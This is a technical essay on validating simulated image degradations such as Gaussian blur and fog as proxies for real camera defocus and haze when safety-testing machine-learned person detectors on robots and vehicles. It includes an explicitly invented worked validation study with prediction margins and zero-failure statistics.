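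Simple blur and blending tests are easy to run, and a failure on one is reason to investigate even if nobody has validated the proxy. The failure may be a false alarm, for instance if uniform blur was applied to a nearby worker whom the real lens would have kept sharp. A pass supports a safety claim only if the developer can show that, for the objects that matter, the proxy is at least as hard for the detector as real defocus or haze.

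In its strictest form, this means that the detector misses under blur every person it would miss under defocus. A weaker version, which may be enough for some claims, requires the miss rate under blur to be at least as high as under defocus for each important group, such as distant people or people lying down. An average over everyone is not enough, because it can hide a high miss rate among small figures, as in the invented test set in the previous section.

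Developers can make a proxy harder by raising its severity, but at some point good detectors also fail and the test stops being informative. Raising the severity doesn't correct every difference between the proxy and the real condition. For example, a stronger uniform blend may still leave a distant person easier to see against the background than haze would.

Relying on a harsh test also assumes that a detector able to handle strong degradation can handle weaker degradation. *DeepCert* includes a small check of this for uniform blends, using 30 pictures of speed-limit signs and two small classifiers. It found the weakest blend that caused an error, first by testing individual strengths and then by a proof that covers every strength up to the limit. The two methods agreed on all 30 pictures, so the tests had missed no errors at weaker strengths. Large detectors may behave less regularly,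 and testing several severities is a precaution that takes little extra work.

### Four uses of a proxy

How much validation a proxy needs depends on what the developer does with the result:

| Use | What the developer has to show | Likely result of a bad proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses | The mutator works as intended | Wasted investigation, or a weakness left for other tests to find |
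| Comparing versions | The proxy ranks similar detectors in the same order as the target | A worse version replaces a better one |
| Supporting evidence | The proxy is at least as hard as the target for the objects that matter, or its error has a known limit | Too much confidence in a claim that also has other support |
| Sole evidence | Every link in the chain holds throughout the operating conditions | An unsafe machine in use |

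Comparing two versions of a detector is less demanding than accepting one, because an error that affects both versions equally cancels out. The comparison is still risky if only one version was trained on the proxy. Which version is more accurate can also depend on severity. Of the two best traffic-sign classifiers in the *DeepCert* experiments, one was slightly more accurate on clear pictures (98.8 per cent, against 98.4), but the other was more accurate once the blend strength exceeded about 0.7.

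A detector can also win a comparison without being safe. Gauerhof points out in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* that the best method may still not be good enough, while one that scores lower on average may be safe if it meets the safety requirements. For example, a detector that misses more people 200 metres away but nobody within braking distance could be the right choice for a slow robot.

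A blur test can provide supporting evidence for settings between those covered by a few physical tests. If the detector passes with a real lens at two focus settings, and the blur test tracked its drop in performance at both, the blur results make it more plausible that nothing unusual happens at the settings in between.

A proxy result is hard to justify as the only evidence, because none of the experiments described so far tested a detector through a real misfocused lens. Blur alone would be easiest to justify for a robot that only has to detect people well beyond its camera's hyperfocal distance, and that stays safe even if the detector does somewhat worse than expected.

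### Limits set by human eyesight

Some failures deserve attention no matter how unrealistic the proxy is. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues propose that a detector should withstand any change that would not alter what a person perceives in the picture. They say every detector should withstand changes that people cannot see, but the developer has to argue the case for each visible change that leaves the object recognizable.

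Hu and colleagues tested the detector YOLOv4 on one street picture with added random noise. Using a formula based on human vision, they estimated that people would start to notice the noise at a variance of 0.067, but YOLOv4 already mistook a sign for a traffic light at 0.001. The noise also led it to detect a car that it had missed in the original picture.

The limit looks doubtful. If brightness ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, a variance of 0.067 means that pixels typically change by about 66 of the 255 levels in an ordinary image, which anybody would notice. A variance of 0.001 means a change of about 8 levels, which looks like light grain. The mistake is still striking because a person could easily read the scene, but the example shows that developers should check such formulas against real viewers.

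The 2018 Carnegie Mellon study found the same kind of weakness with image degradations that people could barely perceive. Failures like these suggest that the picture still contains the information needed to detect the object, but the detector doesn't use it. A developer has reason to fix this weakness even if no lens produces exactly the blur in the test.

Human eyesight can also set the upper limit of a test. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) strengthened each image change until they could no longer understand the scene, and used the level just before that as the maximum. This avoids counting it as a network failure when the network misses something nobody could see. But the maximum only limits what to expect from the network. If fog hides a worker from both people and detectors, the vehicle still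 has to avoid the worker, perhaps by slowing down or using radar.

For both limits, as Hu and colleagues note, testing can show that a detector breaks a requirement but cannot prove that it meets it.

### Camera settings that change together

A blur test usually changes only the blur, but a real camera responds to dim light in several ways at once. It may open the aperture, which increases the blur of anything out of focus; lengthen the exposure, which smears anything that moves; or raise the ISO, which amplifies the signal and makes noise more visible.

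If the example camera from earlier sections opens its aperture from 1.5 to 3 mm, it collects four times as much light, but every defocus blur doubles in width. A person walking across the view at 1.5 metres a second, 20 metres away, moves 150 pixels a second in the picture. They smear by 0.15 pixel in an exposure of a thousandth of a second and by 3 pixels in a fiftieth of a second. A misfocused camera at dusk can therefore produce a wide disc, a sideways smear and heavy grain in the same picture, while a Gaussian blur of a daylight picture gives a smooth, noise-free image.

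Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, measured how much the effect of one corruption depends on the others. They generated ten random networks of cause and effect, each linking five corruptions so that the severity of one could influence the severity of another. They applied the resulting mixtures to ImageNet pictures and measured how many points of accuracy three classifiers lost when one corruption went from absent to its lowest level. The results for Gaussian blur, alone and in three of the mixtures, were:

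| Classifier | Blur alone | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 | Mixture 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 8.2 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Swin | 9.3 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

Blur reduced each classifier's accuracy less in the mixtures than it did alone, probably because the other corruptions had already caused many of the errors. Those corruptions also added to the total loss, and in mixture 2, reduced contrast alone lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 27 points. A blur-only test would overstate the share of the loss due to blur and could badly understate the total. It could also lead to choosing the wrong classifier, because Swin lost more accuracy than ConvNeXt to blur alone but slightly less in mixtures 1 and 3.

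The mixtures were random, so they show that interactions can matter but not how large they are in a real camera. The experiment also tested classifiers rather than detectors. A better test for a particular robot would start from a light level, work out the exposure, aperture and amplification its camera would use, and apply the resulting motion blur, defocus and noise together.

Drenkow and colleagues also describe a method for estimating from ordinary recordings how much each setting affects accuracy, without a separate test for each. It requires pictures from varied conditions, the settings behind each picture, and a diagram of which settings influence which others. In the simulated mixtures, the estimates were off by less than one point on average. They had to simulate the pictures because public datasets rarely include the settings. A robot maker can record exposure time, aperture and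 ISO with every frame, and could use the method to compare the effects of dim light in the field with those in its simulations.

### From the detector to the vehicle

A robot sees the same person in many frames, so it can tolerate some missed detections. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method for building safety cases developed at the University of York, describes a pedestrian detector that is right 80 per cent of the time. The car compensates by taking the majority result over several frames. If errors were independent, the majority over five frames would be right about 94 per cent of the time.

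Blur and haze undermine this calculation because they persist across frames. If a misfocused lens hides a person in one frame, it will probably hide them in the next. In the extreme case where all five frames succeed or fail together, the majority is still right only 80 per cent of the time. A developer therefore can't measure a miss rate on separate blurred images and assume that combining frames will correct the misses. A test on video sequences would show how long the misses last, which matters more for braking than the average miss rate.

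Lambertenghi and colleagues tested both a single component and a complete driving task. The component was SegFormer, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, which they scored by intersection over union. For the driving task, the network DAVE-2 steered and controlled the speed of a simulated car directly from camera pictures. It drove ten roads at five severities of each image change, which makes 50 drives in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. The table gives averages over the severities:

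| Image change | SegFormer score | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 0.58 | 94% | 94% |
| Defocus disc | 0.57 | 96% | 100% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |

Gaussian blur and the defocus disc had similar effects on the SegFormer score and on driving, although 50 drives are too few to read much into the small differences. For the other changes, the score predicted driving performance poorly. Fog lowered it about as much as blur did but caused far more failed drives in Udacity. Impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels very bright or dark, lowered the score most but barely affected driving. In Udacity, snow had little effect on the score but a large effect on driving.

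The mismatch between the SegFormer and DAVE-2 results is weaker evidence about the step from component to vehicle than it appears, because part of it could come from differences between the networks, their tasks and their images. Neither network is an object detector. The difference between the two simulators is more informative because DAVE-2 performed the same task in both, though Lambertenghi and colleagues trained it separately for each. Because any one simulator has reduced fidelity, a vehicle result can be as specific to its setting as a component result.

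In the same experiments, SegFormer averaged 0.56 over five levels of simple fog on computer-generated streets, but only 0.37 on the same streets with fog rendered as part of the scene. It scored 0.29 at the worst level of simple fog, so the simple test did cover the difficulty of the rendered fog. But a developer who looked only at the average would have expected a loss of 0.10, when the loss in rendered fog was 0.30.

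### Guidance on synthetic evidence

The AMLAS guidance allows developers to add synthetic data when real data is too dangerous, too expensive or otherwise infeasible to collect. They must record how they made the synthetic data and justify treating the simulated conditions as realistic enough. They must also identify the gaps between the simulation and the real world, and show that those gaps are "not material in the construction of a safe system".

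A developer who relies on a Gaussian blur test needs to list how it differs from defocus and give evidence that each difference is small for the robot in question. The guidance does not set a minimum correlation or a maximum error, so the developer has to propose and defend a standard.

The guidance also requires developers to report test results in terms that mean something to a safety engineer, so "visibility of 200 metres" is better than "blend of 0.5". They must keep the final test data away from the team that trains the model. This reduces the risk that the team tunes a detector to the proxy, although a team that knows the test uses Gaussian blur can still train on Gaussian blur. Wherever possible, developers should test the integrated system on the actual machine or with its real hardware in the loop. If they use a simulator, they need to show that it represents the operating environment,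 and the guidance warns that simulators often handle sensor noise badly.

The guidance itself shows how easily a proxy can fail to match its target. It suggests using the contextual mutators from the 2018 Carnegie Mellon study to test how well a network copes with blur from material on the lens. But dirt on the lens blurs whatever lies behind it at any distance, so a defocus mutator is the wrong model. Blurring one patch of the image, which requires no distance information, would be closer.

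AMLAS covers the machine-learned component, and Paterson and colleagues recommend combining it with standards for the wider system, such as ISO 21448. That standard deals with hazards that can arise in road vehicles without a malfunction, such as a working camera being unable to see through fog, but according to Gauerhof it does not explicitly state how to make machine-learned functions safe. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers the evaluation of autonomous products. Following AMLAS does not establish compliance with any of these documents, so a developer who has to comply with one needs to check its current text for rules on simulated tests.

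### Physical tests or more cheap ones

The main argument for requiring physical tests is that they remove two uncertain steps at once. A photograph taken through a misfocused lens has the right blur, outlines, colours and noise, even if nobody knows which of them matters. Running more blur tests doesn't correct for the difference between simulated blur and real defocus. Suppose a detector misses 30 per cent of 1,000 people in a blur test, but its true miss rate in defocus is 35 per cent. Testing 10,000 people would reduce the margin of error from about 3 points to about 1, but it would also make the developer more confident in an estimate that was still 5 points too low.

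The argument for simple image tests is that physical testing cannot cover all the conditions. The AMLAS guidance gives the example of a system that recognizes 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations without counting lens faults. A developer with money for 20 days on a test track can try only a few of them, probably with a handful of people in similar clothes. A detector could pass those tests and still have a serious weakness that an afternoon of image processing would have revealed.

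Arif and colleagues further reduce the testing needed to cover combinations of image changes. Three changes with six levels each, including zero, give 216 combinations, of which 125 involve all three changes. Their method runs tests with one or two changes and trains a small model to predict the rest. If the changes acted independently, their accuracies could simply be multiplied, so a network that is right 90 per cent of the time under one change and 80 per cent under another would be right 72 per cent of the time under both. The model also learns cases where the changes interact. On five classification tasks, the method predicted the average result for combinations of three or four changes with an error below 7 per cent and needed 60 to 80 per cent fewer runs of the network.

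An error of that size is acceptable for finding weak spots but not for showing that a detector meets a strict limit, and the error for a single combination can be larger than the average. The method also predicts only the results of other simulated tests, so it reduces the work needed to support the first statement in the chain but does not strengthen the later steps.

Proxy tests and physical tests therefore work best in sequence. The developer can use proxy tests to search thousands of combinations for the ones where the detector comes close to its limit, then run most of the physical tests on those. A few physical tests should also cover settings where the detector does well in the proxy tests, chosen partly at random. Otherwise the developer will miss any weakness that the proxy tests can't reveal.

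How much a safety argument should rely on simulation depends on how hard the fault is to reproduce physically. Real defocus is fairly easy to produce. A developer can mount two identical cameras side by side, misfocus one by a known amount, and drive past people while the other records a sharp picture for the annotators. There is therefore little excuse for relying on Gaussian blur alone. Fog of a chosen density is much harder to arrange on an open road, so the argument will have to rely more on simulated haze, and the robot needs a larger safety margin to allow for the simulation's errors.

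## Checking a proxy before relying on it: a worked validation study

Suppose the maker of an orchard robot releases a new version of its person detector every few weeks. Photographing people through a misfocused lens takes days for each version, while a Gaussian blur test takes minutes. The maker wants to know whether the blur test can replace the defocus test for future versions. The study below and its results are invented to show how to find out, but most of its steps have counterparts in published research or in law.

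The closest published protocol is in an annex to Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, the European Union's rules for approving fully automated road vehicles. The annex lists what a manufacturer must show before relying on simulated tests. The regulation doesn't cover farm robots, but its steps carry over well. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended it. According to UN News (2026), new international rules on automated driving also require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria.

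### Decisions to make before testing

The robot maker first writes down the claim that if the lens slips to a focus of 0.5 metres, a version that passes the blur test will lose at most 10 percentage points of its detection rate for people within 40 metres. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to justify the tolerance they choose and to set the required correlation before validation, but it gives no number for either. The maker derives the 10-point limit from how often the robot can miss a person and still stop in time.

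The claim covers detection only, so the maker needs separate evidence about braking. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as perception together with driving behaviour or safety outcomes.

The team next matches the severity of the blur to that of the fault. In the example camera from earlier sections, this fault spreads each point of a person 20 metres away over a disc about 12 pixels wide, which matches a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The team fixes this value before testing and keeps it whatever the results.

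The team then collects 1,000 clear pictures from several farms, each showing one person in a separate scene. They include bright sun and dusk, people standing and lying down, and distances from 1 to 40 metres. The team needs to check the mix of distances against what the robot will meet. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared computer-generated drone pictures with real ones in five kinds of scene. In three of them, about 1 per cent or less of the generated objects were as small as the smallest quarter of the real ones. Faster R-CNN ranked last of four detectors on the generated pictures but first on a standard set of real drone pictures. The comparison doesn't show that the lack of small objects caused this reversal, but a test set with so few of them can't show how a detector handles small objects.

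The team runs each detector on the clear pictures, on copies with Gaussian blur, and on copies altered by a contextual defocus mutator. It also photographs 400 people with two identical cameras side by side, one in focus and one misfocused, and applies both mutators to the sharp pictures, so that each person appears in simple blur, simulated defocus and real defocus. If the contextual mutator predicts the detection losses under real defocus and the Gaussian doesn't, the contextual mutator should become the proxy. If neither predicts them, the simulation probably lacks something important, such as sensor noise.

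Real pictures are still needed even with ready-made software. NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) says the toolkit's comparison with real degraded pictures is still in progress. It advises against using the toolkit as the only validation of a model, for certification, or to predict real performance precisely.

Annotators should draw the boxes on the sharp pictures and transfer them to the misfocused ones, correcting for the small shift between the cameras, because boxes drawn on misfocused pictures may be less accurate. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (Pais, Faccio and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated low light with real dark pictures in three comparisons of 500 people each, matched by size in the picture. A simulation that reproduced the sensor's noise gave detection scores closer to the real ones than dimming the pixels did. Under strict overlap thresholds, however, both simulations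 gave scores that differed from the real ones. This could be because the detector responded differently to real darkness, or because the annotators drew less accurate boxes in the dark pictures.

The team also needs to know how much the detector's results differ between two real cameras when both are in focus. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut used this kind of baseline in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022), comparing real pictures with other real pictures before judging simulated ones. If the detector finds 2 per cent of people with one sharp camera but not with the other, a 2 per cent difference between blur and defocus is no evidence against the proxy.

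Finally, the team sets aside three of its eleven detectors and all the pictures from one farm. The EU regulation requires enough validation scenarios to show that the simulation will perform the same way in other scenarios, and the team can check this directly on the held-out farm.

### Predicting a new version's loss

The remaining eight detectors give these losses, in points of detection rate, on the 400 people with real defocus pictures:

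| Detector | Loss in Gaussian blur | Predicted loss in defocus | Measured loss in real defocus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| F | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| G | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| H | 13 | 11 | 13 |

The best-fitting straight line predicts a defocus loss 2 points below the blur loss. Its predictions range from 3 points too low to 5 points too high. The squared errors add up to 54. Dividing by 6 (eight detectors minus two for the line's slope and intercept) gives 9, whose square root is a residual spread of 3 points.

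For a new detector with a blur loss of *x*, the upper limit on the defocus loss is

predicted loss + *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − x̄)² / Σ(*x*ᵢ − x̄)²)

Here *s* is the residual spread, *n* is the number of detectors, *x*ᵢ are their blur losses and x̄ is the mean of those losses. The multiplier *t* comes from Student's t distribution and allows for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from few detectors. It is 1.94 for a one-sided 95 per cent limit with eight detectors. The last term is close to zero for a detector whose blur loss is near x̄, so the margin is 1.94 × 3 × √1.125, or about 6.2 points.

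To stay within the 10-point limit, a new version therefore needs a predicted loss below about 3.8 points, which means a blur loss below about 5.8. (Since 3.8 is below the average of the eight, the last term lowers the cut-off to 3.6.) Only A and B would have passed, although six of the eight detectors were acceptable. The blur test can clear the most robust versions quickly, but the rest still need a defocus test.

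The average prediction for detectors of this kind is uncertain by only about 2.1 points, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. A team could easily use this margin by mistake, but the maker wants to release one particular version. The prediction for a single version needs a wider margin, because its error isn't averaged with others.

Testing more detectors can reduce the margin only so far. If the spread stayed the same, the margin would be 9.8 points with four detectors and 5.3 with twenty, and it could never fall below 4.9. Reducing it further would require a better proxy.

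The blur test should also predict defocus losses better than their average does. The measured losses have a spread of 4.3 points around that average, and the blur results reduce this uncertainty only a little. The team should repeat the comparison using clean scores as the predictor, for the reasons given earlier.

The margin depends on several assumptions:

- The new version resembles the eight in its design, training data and input size.
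- The relationship is roughly a straight line, and the errors are about equally large along it and follow a bell curve.
- The eight detectors provide separate evidence. Eight near-copies of one network could have a small spread that says little about the next network.
- The 400 people are typical. All the detectors saw the same people, so if those people happened to be easy to find in defocus, the whole line would be too low and the spread wouldn't reveal it.

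The three held-out detectors give a rough check of the margin, since each should lose less in real defocus than its upper limit. All three will stay below their limits about 86 per cent of the time if the margin covers 95 per cent of new detectors, and about half the time if it covers only 80 per cent. Passing this check therefore can't confirm the margin.

A maker who only wants to know which of two versions is better needs a different calculation. Zhi and colleagues repeatedly resampled the real and the generated pictures and measured the score difference between each pair of models. They counted a pair as preserved only if the same model was clearly better on both sets. In one test, they compared four models for detecting road debris, using 76 real pictures and 200 generated ones. All four scored lower on the generated pictures, but the same model was clearly the best on both sets. Three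 of the six pairs were preserved, and the other three were too close to call. The robot maker should likewise treat a close pair as unsettled, not as a success for the proxy.

### Counting the people missed only in defocus

The average loss doesn't show whether blur and defocus make the detector miss the same people. Chen and Negrut (2024) compared individual objects in *Instance Performance Difference*. They paired each rock in a real photograph of imitation lunar terrain with the same rock in a simulated picture, and measured how well the detector's box overlapped the correct one in each. For a detector trained on real photographs, the overlap differed by 0.23 on average with one simulation method and by 0.32 with another, so the first method was closer to reality. They warn that average precision can be misleading when comparing simulated pictures with real ones.

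For a safety claim, the direction of each difference matters too, because only the people missed in defocus but found in blur are cases of false assurance. For one of its detectors, the team counts the differences in each direction among the 1,000 people in its main set, using the contextual mutator as the target:

| Distance | People | Same result in both | Missed only in defocus | Missed only in blur |
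|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 150 | 141 | 0 | 9 |
| 5–20 m | 650 | 639 | 4 | 7 |
| 20–40 m | 200 | 174 | 24 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 954 | 28 | 18 |

The two tests agree on 95 per cent of people, but 24 of the 28 cases of false assurance involve people more than 20 metres away, or 12 per cent of the people at that distance. Overall agreement is still high because most people in the set are closer. False assurance can also be concentrated among people who are crouching or partly behind leaves, so the team should list the groups that matter before it sees the results.

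#### What zero failures can show

The detector had no cases of false assurance under 5 metres, the distance at which a miss is most dangerous. However, 150 people are too few to show that the true rate is tiny. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no cases among *n* independent people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

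*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact form, which the rule of three approximates, for small medical trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. With no cases among 150 people, the true rate could still be about 2 per cent. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the team needs about 3,000 people with no cases. If one case turns up, it needs about 4,700 people in all, and it must plan for that possibility in advance instead of adding people until the result looks good.

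The rule applies to each group separately. A team that wants to show a rate below 0.1 per cent for people lying down must test about 3,000 of them, however many standing people it has tested. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same practice in drug safety, where specialists calculate limits for particular ages and sexes.

The limit also applies only to the target in the test, which here is simulated defocus.

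#### Why video frames don't count separately

When pictures come from video, each further picture from the same approach to a person adds little evidence, because it shows the same coat against the same trees in the same light. A camera that takes 7.5 pictures a second produces 75 during a ten-second approach, so 3,000 pictures can come from only 40 approaches.

If the team counts each approach once, it has 40 cases, and the upper limit is 7.2 per cent instead of 0.1. Separate approaches may also share a cause of failure. For example, the 2017 orchard benchmark included only eleven people. If a detector's failures depend mostly on a person's build or clothing, a test on all the benchmark's pictures has about eleven independent cases, and zero failures would give an upper limit of 24 per cent. Running eight detectors on the same people doesn't multiply the number of independent cases by eight.

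The team should therefore count each person once per scene, and recruit more people and visit more places instead of recording longer videos. It also has to hold out whole farms, because the check would be far too easy if frames from the same video appeared in both the held-out set and the rest of the data.

#### An objection to the upper limit

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback criticize treating the upper limit as a cautious estimate. They argue that this can backfire when someone uses the limit in a later calculation, and that analysts should instead combine the data with their prior knowledge.

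Suppose the robot maker has tested 300 people close to the robot and 3,000 people farther away, with no false assurance in either group. The upper limits on the rate of false assurance are 1 per cent for near people and 0.1 per cent for far people. If the maker treats these limits as the expected rates, it will conclude that near people are ten times more at risk and may spend its budget on them, even though the limits differ only because it tested fewer near people. The optics suggest that near people are at lower risk, since they are larger in the picture.

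Previous knowledge is a good guide to where to test next, so the objection holds for planning, but it is weaker for the final safety claim. An assessor who doubts that Gaussian blur represents defocus has no reason to accept the maker's prior belief that it does, so the claim should rest on the test data alone.

### Using blur tests to reduce the number of real ones

The maker can also keep a small defocus test for every version and use blur results to make its estimate more precise. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this that combines a few expensive real tests with many cheap ones.

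For the robot, the team would photograph *n* people in real defocus and apply Gaussian blur to the sharp pictures of the same people. It would also run the blur test on *k* other people. If the detector misses more of the *k* people in blur than of the *n* people, the *n* people were probably easier than average, so the method raises the estimated miss rate in defocus. The size of the correction depends on ρ, the correlation between misses in blur and in defocus across people. With the best correction, the variance of the estimate falls to this fraction of its original value:

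1 − ρ² · *k*/(*k* + *n*)

In the invented two-by-two table from the discussion of case prediction, the correlation between the two kinds of miss is 0.5. At that correlation, adding 4,000 people in simple blur to 400 in real defocus cuts the variance of the estimate by 23 per cent, making it as precise as an estimate from about 520 people in real defocus alone. With a correlation of 0.9, it would be as precise as an estimate from about 1,500.

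Luo and colleagues found similarly large differences. For a car at road junctions, simulated and real measurements of the distance to the nearest vehicle had a correlation of 0.995. Adding 781 simulated drives to 138 real ones gave as precise an average as 807 real drives alone would have. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the simulation barely helped until they trained a model to correct its results. They used separate data to train the correction and to estimate the average.

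This approach is safer than replacing the defocus test because the real pictures correct the estimate for each new version. A poor proxy saves little work but doesn't by itself create false assurance. But the method assumes that both sets of people reflect the mix of conditions in the robot's real work. Luo and colleagues also note that an average may not capture safety-critical failures.

### When to reject, add a margin or repeat

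The team should reject the proxy for a group of people if the rate of false assurance in that group is above the limit set in advance. In the invented study, this rules out Gaussian blur for people more than 20 metres away. The maker can narrow the claim to people within 20 metres, but it then has to recalculate the losses for those people alone. It also has to check the new claim on the held-out farm, because it chose the boundary after seeing the results.

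The proxy is also not worth using if it predicts losses no better than clean scores do, or if the margin is so large that almost no version can pass. If a held-out detector loses more than its upper limit, the team should find out why before relying on the line. Adding that detector to the other eight would widen the margin but leave no held-out detector to test the new margin on.

An extra margin is reasonable for an error that the team has measured and stays about the same size. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to estimate the uncertainty in their inputs, settings and modelling assumptions, work out its effect on the results, and add safety margins to match. If the distance the lens slips varies from robot to robot, for example, the team can repeat the real defocus test at the largest slip it expects and lower the blur cut-off by the additional loss. A margin can't make up for conditions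 the study left out. If no pictures show people at dusk, the team has no basis for choosing how many points to add.

A successful validation may no longer apply when conditions change. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) uses the term "validity domain" for the conditions under which a simulation is good enough, and stresses that a simulation is valid only for the application in which it was validated. For the blur test, the validity domain includes the camera, the kind of detector and the scenes.

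A change in training data is the easiest to overlook. Jakab and colleagues also trained three detectors on their blurred street scenes and tested them on scenes with the same blur. Each detector's mean average precision was less than 2 per cent lower than that of a version trained and tested on sharp scenes. They suggest that an out-of-focus camera may not matter much for detection. But the detectors had already trained on the test blur, and the experiment included no real defocus.

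The maker can decide in advance which changes require new tests:

| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Lens, aperture or pixel size | The blur has a different width and may depend more on distance | The severity match and the whole study |
| Blurred pictures added to the training data | The detector may have learned the proxy | Real defocus tests of several retrained versions, and a new line |
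| Architecture or input size | The eight detectors no longer resemble the new one | All three tests on several detectors of the new kind |
| New crops, working hours or speed | People may appear in conditions or at distances that the study left out | Both mutators and real defocus in the new conditions |
| None of these | Many small changes can add up | A real defocus test of a randomly chosen version from time to time |

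The EU regulation allows manufacturers to carry over results from previous assessments, so they don't necessarily have to start again after a small change. They must record what changed in each release of the simulation software and be able to trace every result to the release that produced it. Under the UN's rules for driver-assistance systems, as published on EUR-Lex, the assessor may ask for either simulated or physical tests to be repeated if their results don't match closely enough, and the manufacturer must explain the difference.
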